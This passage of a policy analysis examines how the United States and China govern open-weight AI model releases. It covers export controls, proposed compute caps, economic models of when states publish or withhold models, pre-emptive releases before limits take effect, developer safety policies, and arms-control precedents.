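The administration has considered several ways to reduce Americans' use of Chinese models without a general ban. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which relays an Axios report, describes cybersecurity warnings, limits on government purchasing and other regulatory pressure. In 2025 Commerce also considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to listed companies. The article describes a listing as a way to block Americans from using the laboratories' technology. The case of Z.ai (also called Zhipu)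 suggests that a listing alone would not do much to block that use, since Z.ai is already on the list and anyone can still download its weights.

Silicon Valley mostly opposed restrictions when they came up again after K3's release in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter warning lawmakers against "premature restrictions on open models". About two dozen companies and groups signed it, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. Some signatories publish open models or sell computing to people who use them.

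The case for restrictions has grown stronger as Chinese models have become better at hacking. The House committees cite an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which its developer had withheld from general release five months earlier. They say someone could strip the safeguards from the published weights for a few thousand dollars of computing. They also describe attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

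A domestic ban, such as barring Airbnb from using Qwen, would address the dangers of dependence on Chinese suppliers and of flaws hidden in a model, but it would not stop a criminal abroad from downloading DeepSeek. Uren finds the committees vague about such flaws, which could exist in any AI system, and notes that DoorDash already treats its models' outputs as untrusted and checks the files it downloads.

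By early December 2026, the proposals had reached different stages:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Exclude DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems | In force under a Department of Homeland Security order made public in October |
| Exclude all Chinese models from federal systems and contract work | Recommended by the House committees in November |
| Remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure | Recommended by the House committees in November |
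| Require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models | Discussed by the Treasury and the White House science office, with no decision reported |
| Put more Chinese laboratories on the Entity List over distillation | Considered, with no action by mid-October |
| Ban Chinese open models for everyone | Discussed in July but not adopted |

The committees made 12 recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. One was a "national American open-weight initiative" that would combine public computing, shared testing and lawful access to leading American models for training. Such access would amount to approved distillation. If the leading companies agreed to it, it would do more for American open models than anything in the 2025 plan.

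Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The Republicans who chair the two committees will lose those posts in January, so others will decide what happens to the recommendations. The incoming majority has promised to investigate AI companies and chip exports to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but the form of its AI legislation was still unclear at the start of December.

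### How the two governments' instruments compare

Both governments praise open models, and neither has a general rule requiring private companies to publish them. They differ more in what they fund and in how they could block a release.

| Instrument | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Action Plan of 2025, with the decision left to developers | Cabinet plans and Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026 |
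| Money | Research funding, tax treatment of training costs and the NAIRR pilot | Cheap electricity, computing vouchers, state investment and some local money for open-source work |
| Command | No order to publish; requests and letters to individual companies to limit access | No known order to publish; regulators have broad informal influence over companies |
| Power to stop a release | Export-control letters to individual companies, on contested legal grounds | Registration in force and an export licence proposed, with automatic approval promised for open releases |

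China's general AI subsidies reduce the cost of training and running large models, whereas NAIRR helps researchers who use comparatively little computing. A new American initiative along the lines the committees propose would narrow this gap, but nobody had funded one by early December.

Beijing has more informal control over its companies than Washington does, but Washington's requests have also worked. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 without being ordered to, and Anthropic shut down two models within days of releasing them because of a single letter. An American developer planning to publish a model with strong hacking skills would probably take a similar request seriously, even if it doubted that the government could enforce it.

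China's draft would require companies to get a licence before sending a Chinese model's weights to foreigners, but foreigners could keep using the model over the internet. The American letter also covered internet use, because Commerce was worried about what foreigners could do with the model's answers. If Commerce's legal theory is sound, the department could presumably also require a licence before a developer publishes weights, since anyone abroad could download them. No American court had endorsed that theory when the controls ended, and the president's executive order disclaims a general licensing power. An administration that wanted to hold back open releases routinely, for instance under a treaty, would probably need clearer authority from Congress.

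## When a state gains more by releasing a model than by accepting a cap

Washington and Beijing can both try to withhold a model, but under a compute cap each would do so only if withholding served it better than publishing. Economic models of AI races and releases offer some guidance on when it would.

### What a cap does to the leader and the follower

American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that ChinaTalk cited in December 2026. A cap could preserve or remove that advantage, depending on what the cap limits.

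Suppose the United States and China stop all new training above 10²⁴ FLOP but keep their existing models. The United States still has stronger models, and China is not allowed to train any to match them, so the cap preserves the American lead. A freeze on chip production has a similar effect, because the United States keeps its larger stock of chips for running models and doing experiments.

Limits on existing models and chips work against the leader. If an agreement required both sides to shut down models above the ceiling, or to hold equal numbers of chips, the United States would give up more. Even a limit on new training can favour the follower if the ceiling is high. Under a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, Chinese developers could still do training runs about five times as large as their biggest so far, while xAI could not repeat the run that produced Grok 4.

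An opinion article in The Brussels Times after the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi argues that a slowdown that binds China would freeze the race while America still leads. China is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States and seems to be closing the gap in models, so it would be accepting a cap just as its advantages grow. Chinese leaders may worry more about the dangers of advanced AI than the article assumes.

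Two countries can both gain from a mutual limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause capability work while continuing safety research. The pause lowers the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development without changing the balance of power, so both are better off than if they raced. Even so, each country still has a reason to advance secretly. Gan assumes how much each country values these outcomes.

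### What the state behind gains

Publishing a model can win users abroad who later find switching costly. In a two-period game in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a developer sets its price and openness partly to influence which model a business customer will use once a competitor arrives. The customer's experience with the developer's model in the first period makes staying with that model cheaper. A state whose companies cannot sell the best model might accept low revenue now for that later advantage.

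A free model also reduces what the leader can charge. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which a closed model's daily revenue equals its lead in rating over the best free model. Suppose the free model rates 10, a closed model rates 12, and an upgrade would rate 15. Upgrading raises daily revenue from 2 to 5, a gain of 3. If someone releases a free model rated 13, the old closed model earns nothing and the upgrade earns 2, so the gain from upgrading falls to 2.

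The reward for upgrading falls only because the free model is better than the company's current product. A free model rated 11 would cut revenue from either product by 1 and leave the gain from upgrading at 3. Chinese open models still trail the best closed ones, so they probably reduce American revenue more than they reduce the incentive to build the next model. Governments may also care less about revenue than about power. A free model that helps a government's researchers catch up could persuade that government that the race is worth entering.

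In *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* (early 2025), Yoon described the logic for a country short of chips. If American companies have already won the race as currently understood, China's best move is "to make winning meaningless" by making strong AI free. Free models have not yet had that effect, since American companies earned far more in 2026 than when Yoon wrote.

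Release also gives third countries a stake in open models. Companies and governments that build on Chinese weights may oppose a treaty that stops the next release, or demand exemptions. Singapore's national language model already depends on Alibaba's Qwen3. Beijing could gather such objections through WAICO, the China-led intergovernmental organisation.

American restrictions may also make open models more attractive to Chinese developers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that after policy events, Chinese developers increased their activity on open-source model repositories substantially more than American developers did. The growth of Chinese AI over the same period could explain some of the increase. A cap that Chinese developers saw as another form of containment might have the same effect as the restrictions.

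Finally, a state that regularly publishes open-weight models can offer to withhold its next one in return for chips, sanctions relief or a lower compute cap for its rival. The offer covers only future models, and it has value only if the rival believes the state would otherwise publish. China's proposed export licence would make the offer more credible, since officials could show that they have the power to block a release.

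### What release costs

A published model can help criminals and whoever the state fears most, a worry that Chinese officials raised in the summer of 2026. But much of the harm falls on other countries, and a government thinking only of its own interests will ignore that harm. For example, attackers reportedly used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks. The harm to the state's own security can therefore be much smaller than the harm to the world.

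The state's companies also lose sales. In the economic model in *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), a developer that opens its AI gives up its share of the revenue that others earn with it and gains reputation instead, valued at some fraction of the AI's performance. Yoon points out that foreign companies can refine Chinese models and outcompete the Chinese companies that made them.

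A state that is behind may help the leader more than itself by publishing its training methods along with a model's weights. ChinaTalk notes that China has produced important efficiency innovations, but that these spill over to American laboratories. Those laboratories can apply a better method with 16 times the compute.

### An illustrative model of the decision

Suppose a state publishes a model whenever the benefit of release exceeds the harm to security. In illustrative, unitless numbers, the benefit is 5 for each of three successive generations of models, while the harm rises from 1 to 3 to 6 as the models become better at dangerous work such as hacking. The state publishes the first two generations, for net gains of 4 and 2, but withholds the third because publishing it would bring a net loss of 1.

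A released model becomes less useful and less dangerous as stronger models overtake it, which happens soon without a cap. A cap keeps the model near the top for longer, so both the benefit and the harm from releasing it increase. This changes the state's choice only if one increases enough relative to the other.

| Effect of the cap | Benefit | Costs for the three generations | Models the state publishes |
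|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 5 | 1, 3, 6 | Two |
| Benefit and cost both double | 10 | 2, 6, 12 | Two |
| Benefit doubles, cost rises by half | 10 | 1.5, 4.5, 9 | Three |
| Benefit rises by half, cost triples | 7.5 | 3, 9, 18 | One |

If a model's main danger is that it finds software flaws, the harm from releasing it may grow less than the benefit, because defenders can fix the flaws over time while the model continues to attract users. If the main danger is that someone could post-train it into a more dangerous model, the harm may grow much more. The cap would prevent other developers from training a comparable starting model, so the published weights would be their best way around the cap.

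The state also has to consider what the agreement is worth. Suppose it values the cap at 10 and sees a 50% chance that its partners will leave if it publishes, an expected loss of 5. When the benefit and cost both double, the two earlier models bring net gains of 8 and 4, so the state publishes only the earliest, because only its gain exceeds 5. If the agreement does not mention weights and the state puts the chance of collapse at 10%, the expected loss is 1 and it publishes both. A state can therefore accept a cap on training and keep publishing as long as the other members tolerate it.

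### What published models of release find

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to estimate the harm to security. It considers a planner who counts everyone's gains and losses when deciding what to do with a finished model that has both useful and dangerous skills. The planner can choose controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by release, open weights with safeguards, or open weights with minimal restrictions. If the planner withholds the weights, well-resourced adversaries and defenders each find a substitute after a random delay. They might develop, steal or distil one, or use another company's release.

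How much a release adds for a group depends on how soon that group would have found a substitute anyway. In Commey's main example, adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find one and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of these adversaries would already have a substitute, so release gives access to the remaining 39%. It also gives access to 50% of the defenders. Casual attackers who could not have found a substitute gain almost the full capability of the model.

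A compute cap would lengthen these delays by blocking the training of new substitutes. If the average wait for adversaries rose to three years, release would give access to 72% of them after one year instead of 39%. The 72% figure is inferred from Commey's formula, not reported in the paper, and the wait would rise less if adversaries could still steal weights or distil closed models. The calculation suggests that a cap raises the security risk of release most for capabilities that few people have.

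Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an adequate model, so withholding another one deprives it of nothing. This describes China's position towards the United States in 2026 fairly well, because American laboratories already have stronger models than K3. Beijing's main security worry about publishing K3 would be its use by criminals and less capable governments. Publishing the best closed American model, by contrast, would give Chinese developers something they do not have.

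In Commey's main example, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model 1.72 years before everyone else, and open weights with safeguards are a close second. When Commey varied 13 inputs across 2,048 combinations, open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Commey chose the input ranges rather than measuring them, so these shares are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones.

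*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result about early access. In its game, a laboratory chooses when each side gets the model, and then a defender and an attacker compete over software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and wait for people to install it, while the attacker needs only a working exploit. If both sides get the model at once, the attacker keeps this advantage, but giving it to the defender early makes up for the difference. The estimates of each side's abilities come from a panel of language models playing experts, so they are weaker evidence than the structure of the argument. A state could reduce the harm it suffers from a release in the same way, by giving its own defenders the model several months before publishing it.

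In theory, releasing models could also slow the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan models three laboratories that start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and compete to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months when they race and 69 months under a common rule that limits the share of compute devoted to research. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under the rule, because none could get ahead by working faster.

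Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that laboratories keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals. The result has little bearing on release by only one state, since the other state could use what was published and keep its own work secret.

The remaining models are less useful for predicting what a state would do. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) studies a race in which the winner takes the whole prize and each developer may open its work fully or partly. It shows that determining whether the race has a stable pattern of all-or-nothing choices is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) covers a single company's trade-off between faster improvement through outside contributions and immediate profit from licensing.

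### Unpublished models and secret training

A state could also get around a cap by keeping a strong model unpublished or by training a new one in secret. The options differ in who ends up with the capability.

| | Publish the weights | Keep a model unpublished | Train in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a cap on training? | No, if the run was legal | No, if the run was legal | Yes, if the run is above the limit |
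| Who gains the capability | Anyone with enough hardware | The developer and its government | The developer and its government |
| How others would find out | The release is public | Disclosure, leaks or later use of the model | Inspections, intelligence or leaks |
| Can the state undo it? | No | Yes, it can delete or publish the model | It can stop the run and delete the result |

Keeping a model unpublished suits a state that is ahead. The model gives it an advantage that a cap prevents others from matching, and other states may not know how large that advantage is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its model of an AI race by assuming that rivals see a company's internal capabilities only after a delay. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China tell each other about their internal capabilities, partly so that each can judge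 how close the other is to dangerous systems. Such exchanges would make hidden models less useful only if each government could check the other's reports.

Secret training is more valuable than either alternative because the new model can exceed the cap, but discovery could end the agreement. Gan's model of a pause suggests that cheating becomes harder to deter over time. Installed compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less time to catch up with the leader, whose progress is frozen. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and 5.74 months after two years.

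The agreement depends on the other country having time to respond, which in the example means at least 6.89 months. The pause provides that much time until about month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and the example assumes that countries keep adding chips. A cap that also limited chip production would give inspectors more time.

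These results suggest that when inspections are strict, the lagging state does better to publish a model than to train one in secret, because release carries no risk of detection under a cap that covers only training. Publishing is also better than keeping a model private if the state lacks the chips to serve it widely, or if the model is too weak to bring a military advantage. The state would be more likely to keep the model secret if the model were better than any its rival had.

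The leading state has less reason to publish its best model, although it may publish weaker ones to keep developers from adopting foreign alternatives. Publishing would also bring its rival closer. A follower that has caught up with the leader has less distance to cover by cheating, so Gan's response window would shrink. This is an inference from Gan's account of diffusion, because Gan's model has no separate term for published weights.

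### How much China depends on following the United States

The incentives would change again if only the United States adopted a cap. ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that Chinese laboratories were about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. The newsletter calls following this work "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Drafting includes distillation, buying training data and practice tasks cheaply once they are no longer new, reading about methods that others have shown to work, and stealing secrets.

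The estimate of the current gap comes from Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. ChinaTalk's estimate of the gap without drafting relies mainly on IFP, which calculates from past growth in capability that a 16-fold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. That leaves about 6.5 months, which is close to Epoch's average.

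That agreement is encouraging, but the distillation estimate rests on little evidence, some of it from DeepSeek's experiments with R1. ChinaTalk estimates that drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months because it includes more than distillation. The newsletter also suggests that the true gap is probably about two months wider than release dates imply, since Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months. Adding those two months would give a gap of roughly eight to nine months with drafting and 15 to 16 without it.

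Other evidence supports some dependence but doesn't settle how much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release despite limited public information, so laboratories can follow a leader without distilling its models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the gains from distillation as uneven, with large jumps in some skills, and most distillation as fairly ordinary data processing.

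New defences may have reduced the benefit since then. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' reasoning, along with related measures, cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. But Chinese laboratories can still see the actions a model takes when it writes code and uses tools, learn from them, and check the code with tests. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also warns that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of models they distil. An American cap would not take those gains away.

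ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down alone without necessarily losing its lead over China. It could limit laboratories' inputs, such as compute, or make them hold finished models longer before release. Release delays would shrink the lead only slightly, because Chinese developers would also wait longer for new models to learn from. Limits on compute would use up part of the lead but, according to the newsletter, are unlikely to eliminate it.

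If 16 times the compute gives a lead of 13 months, each halving of American compute would shorten that lead by roughly three months. A compute limit that halved it once would therefore cut the lead before drafting from 13 months to just under 10. If Chinese laboratories always recover half of the lead by drafting, the remaining gap would be about five months. If they always recover a fixed 6.5 months, it would be about three. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and the answer could change as distillation becomes harder.

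A fixed ceiling on American training runs threatens the American lead more than a one-time cut does, because Chinese runs could keep growing past the ceiling. ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months is not an estimate of how long that would take. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's, and the two can differ a great deal. In Gan's paper, a follower that starts six months behind a leader that has stopped takes 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper's estimate that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader is derived from those assumptions, not measured.

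Tighter controls could make a US-only cap last longer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that cutting off China's access to American chips, models and chipmaking tools could extend the US lead to years. That would require much stricter enforcement than Washington has managed so far.

If Chinese developers overtook capped American laboratories, China would lose more by publishing its models. An American laboratory barred from a large training run could download the Chinese weights and post-train them with the compute it still had. Beijing would then have the same reasons for secrecy as any country in the lead, and the licence proposed in October 2026 would give it a legal way to stop a release.

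## Releasing models before a limit takes effect

A state that expects to join a compute cap can let its companies publish strong models before the cap takes effect. An early release weakens a cap that exempts public models or whose threshold rises with the strongest public model. It also weakens the cap if developers' own safety policies let them relax their safeguards once a rival has released a comparable model. The evidence comes from export controls, company policies and older arms treaties, so applying it to a compute cap is an inference.

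### Exemptions for models already public

Regulators usually exempt published technology because they cannot take it back. China's draft export catalogue leaves out anything that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes, according to the commerce ministry's announcement of the draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on commercial exports, also exclude "published" software and technology, according to *The Parting Blow*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary of the January 2025 US export rule on AI. Without such exemptions, companies would need a licence to send foreigners a file that foreigners can already download.

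Under the exemption, whether a company needs a licence can depend on the day it publishes a model's weights. If two Chinese companies each finish a model with 2.5 trillion parameters in the same week, the one that publishes its weights the day before the final catalogue takes effect never needs a licence for them, while the one that publishes a day later does. ChinaTalk concluded that this gave companies an incentive to rush out models above the thresholds before the rule became final.

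A compute cap would create a similar incentive to release models early. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, if a 10²⁶ FLOP model were published the day before the treaty took effect, anyone could post-train it with up to 10²³ FLOP, although nobody could legally train its equivalent from scratch.

In China, a company that trusts the promise of automatic approval for open releases gains little from releasing a model early, though the promise is not yet binding. An early release would matter most for a model with strong hacking skills, which one of the draft's outright bans might cover.

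### Chinese releases between October and December 2026

Four Chinese models give some indication of whether companies rushed. The draft's size threshold is 2 trillion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Launched on 23 October; weights published on 4 November |
| Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Launched on 16 November with closed weights |
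| Z.ai's GLM-5.4 | Built on a model with 750 billion | Released on 23 November |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.5 | About 3 trillion | Planned for November; not released by early December |

Kimi K3.1 Pro best fits the incentive to release before a limit takes effect. Moonshot published the model's weights 11 days before comments closed on the ministries' draft. But The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company had set the publication date when it launched the model. The weights came out 12 days after launch, about the same interval as for K3 in July. Moonshot must also have started the extra post-training before the ministries published their draft on 16 October.

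Alibaba, by contrast, launched Qwen4-Max without open weights the day after the consultation closed, when the catalogue was not yet final and the exemption was still available. Earlier Qwen flagships had come with open weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba promised smaller versions of the new series soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, but they may fall below the size threshold anyway. The company apparently preferred control of its best model to a guaranteed exemption.

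Z.ai could not have released GLM-5.5 sooner. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, attributes the model's delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation. One source said that new US limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another estimated that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027. A company can release a model before a limit takes effect only if it has already trained it, so a shortage of compute restricts how much it can publish in time.

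The companies also did not rush out models with strong hacking skills. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot all reduced the hacking skills of their new models. The registration duty already in force may also have discouraged a rush. MiniMax registered "some recently released and upcoming models", according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, so it was evidently preparing to publish under the new procedure rather than trying to finish before it.

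Companies may have hurried releases earlier, though. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster wrote that officials had begun preparing the revision in the first half of 2026 and had consulted leading companies, according to UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*. Some companies could therefore have known roughly what was coming when Moonshot published K3 on 27 July. Alibaba promised the same month to publish its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). But Moonshot had published K2 in July 2025 and K2.5 in January 2026, so K3 arrived on the company's usual six-month schedule, which makes a rushed release less likely.

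The government did not seem to mind the early releases. On 27 November, the People's Daily article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) praised the publication of K3.1 Pro as an achievement. To prevent pre-emption, officials could have limited the exemption to models published before 16 October, but the announcement sets no such date.

### Thresholds tied to the strongest open model

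A published model can also change what a rule covers in the future. In the last week of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to ArentFox Schiff, officials would generally approve exports to a group of favoured countries and refuse them elsewhere.

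The rule did not control published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open-weight model, according to the White House's summary at the time. Refusing a foreign customer a closed model makes little sense when the customer can download a better one, but the exemption meant that a developer anywhere in the world could narrow the American control by publishing a stronger model.

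When the department issued the rule, the second exemption had no effect. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of the time, had taken about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so every closed model weaker than it was probably already below the 10²⁶ threshold. The exemption would have mattered only if someone had released an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how the threshold would move if regulators judged a model's power by its training compute. The two larger open models are hypothetical.

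| Strongest open-weight model | Licence needed for closed models above | Closed model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Closed model of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | Licence | Licence |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | No licence | Licence |
| 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | No licence | No licence |

In the middle row, a single release raises the threshold from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exempts every closed model in between. The release in the last row would exempt a model as large as xAI's Grok 4. The threshold could only go up, because nobody can withdraw a published model.

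No Chinese company could have moved a threshold measured in training compute by October 2026, because the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold based on test scores would give them more influence. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in late November. If a rule controlled only closed models scoring above the best open one, a Chinese open-weight release scoring 55 would exempt every closed model between 47 and 55, including American ones.

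A threshold based on an index could also move without any new release. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the tests it added. A treaty that used such a threshold would give the organisation that runs the index some control over what the treaty forbids.

A higher threshold does limited damage to export controls because foreigners gain little from the freed models, which are weaker than one that everyone can already download. The damage would be greater if a compute cap let its members train up to the compute of the strongest published model. After a release at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, every member could start new runs of that size with better methods than the original developer had. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, an estimate cited by Scher and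 colleagues, the cap would permit models well beyond the published one, since a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP one year later would produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the day of the release.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of the American rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *advanced compute resources* page. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule, so companies had no chance to show whether they would publish a model to free their closed ones from its controls.

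### Rival releases in developers' safety policies

Before any cap exists, the main limits on the strongest models are the ones developers set for themselves. Several leading developers have policies that require stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. Some of these policies let the developer relax its safeguards in response to what competitors do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with high or critical capability in a dangerous field, such as hacking or biology, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

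An open-weight release would almost automatically come close to meeting the first condition, because recipients can remove the model's safeguards. OpenAI would still have to show that the model was dangerous enough. Kimi K3 would have been weak grounds for a change, because it never reached the most serious outcome in the July 2026 US and UK tests of its ability to exploit software flaws. The House committees cited a finding that Z.ai's newest model builds exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That would be a stronger case, if OpenAI could confirm it.

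OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival, which limits how far it can go. But an open model sets a low standard, because a developer that offers its model only through its own servers can monitor users and block accounts. Almost any safeguards on a hosted model would be stronger than those on downloaded weights.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. The versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI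 safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Under that version, a rival's release can matter even if the model is not especially dangerous. An open-weight model that brings several competitors close to Anthropic would reduce Anthropic's lead, and so reduce the circumstances in which it would pause. The size of this effect depends on what counts as a significant lead. Estimates of the open-weight lag in late 2026 ranged from about three months to six or seven, depending on the tests, and a company that wanted to continue could probably argue that even the longer lag was too short to count.

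When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, it said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", The Indian Express reported. If the frontier includes closed models, each stronger closed model raises the level of hacking skill that Moonshot may publish. OpenAI's clause works in the other direction, letting an open release loosen the safeguards on closed models. In principle, each company's releases could therefore let the other go further while both follow their own rules. There is no evidence that this has happened, and both American companies revise their policies often.

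These clauses do not bind governments, but they reflect an argument that negotiators would probably hear, that restraint is pointless once others have a capability. A state could strengthen that argument by publishing a model shortly before talks on a cap.

### Precedents from arms control

France and China both tested nuclear weapons while negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would forbid all nuclear explosions. Negotiations began in January 1994. France ended a moratorium of more than three years and conducted six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, partly to gather data for computer simulations that would replace testing. China also conducted six tests during the negotiations, the last on 29 July 1996. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and both countries signed it that day. Their behaviour shows that states will hurry to do what a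 treaty is about to forbid, even when this seriously damages their diplomatic relations, and that finishing first can make the treaty easier for them to accept. It does not show that they wanted to weaken the treaty for others. The test data stayed in French and Chinese laboratories, whereas published weights would give every country what the cap was meant to limit.

A dispute over one battleship raised the limits proposed at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the naval powers scrap many of their capital ships, including Japan's new battleship *Mutsu*, which he counted as unfinished. Japan replied that the ship had entered service in October and refused to give it up. In the compromise, Japan kept *Mutsu* and scrapped an older ship, the United States completed two more battleships, and Britain gained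 the right to build two new ones. The proposed tonnage limits rose from 500,000 to 525,000 for the United States and Britain and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan. The case shows how one finished weapon can raise a proposed limit, because rivals want compensation. But Japan had begun building *Mutsu* in 1918, so it was not trying to pre-empt the limits.

### The duty not to defeat a treaty in advance

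Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has agreed to be bound has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, as long as that is not unduly delayed. China joined the convention in 1997. The United States has signed but never ratified it, although American officials regard many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

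The duty under Article 18 begins when a state signs, which is too late to prevent most pre-emptive releases. A state that is still negotiating may publish as many models as it likes. France's last nuclear test came almost eight months before the test-ban treaty opened for signature and China's came eight weeks before, so Article 18 would not have covered either.

After signature, other states would have to show that publishing a model defeats the purpose of a compute cap, which is hard to do. Lawyers' standard example is a state that agrees to hand over an object and destroys it before the treaty takes effect, leaving nothing to perform. After a model is released, states can still stop future training runs under a cap. The claim would be stronger if the treaty's stated purpose were to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading and the published model had such capabilities.

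Article 18 also binds states, not companies. When Moonshot or Meta publishes weights on its own initiative, international law does not normally attribute the decision to the company's government. A release would be easier to attribute to a government that ordered it, or perhaps to one that licensed it, as China proposes to do.

A state can end the duty by announcing that it will not join. In 2000 the United States signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and in 2002 it announced that it would not join. A long delay before a treaty takes effect can also weaken the duty. The test-ban treaty had still not entered into force 30 years after it opened for signature because several states whose ratification it requires had not ratified it.

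Even after a clear violation, the other states could only protest, retaliate or abandon the agreement. They could not recover the weights. National regulators can act faster than treaty members, as China did with its immediate registration duty, but that duty only requires companies to report a release. Article 18 does not require even a report, so any freeze on releases during negotiations would need a separate agreement.

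## Whether current releases are aimed at compute caps

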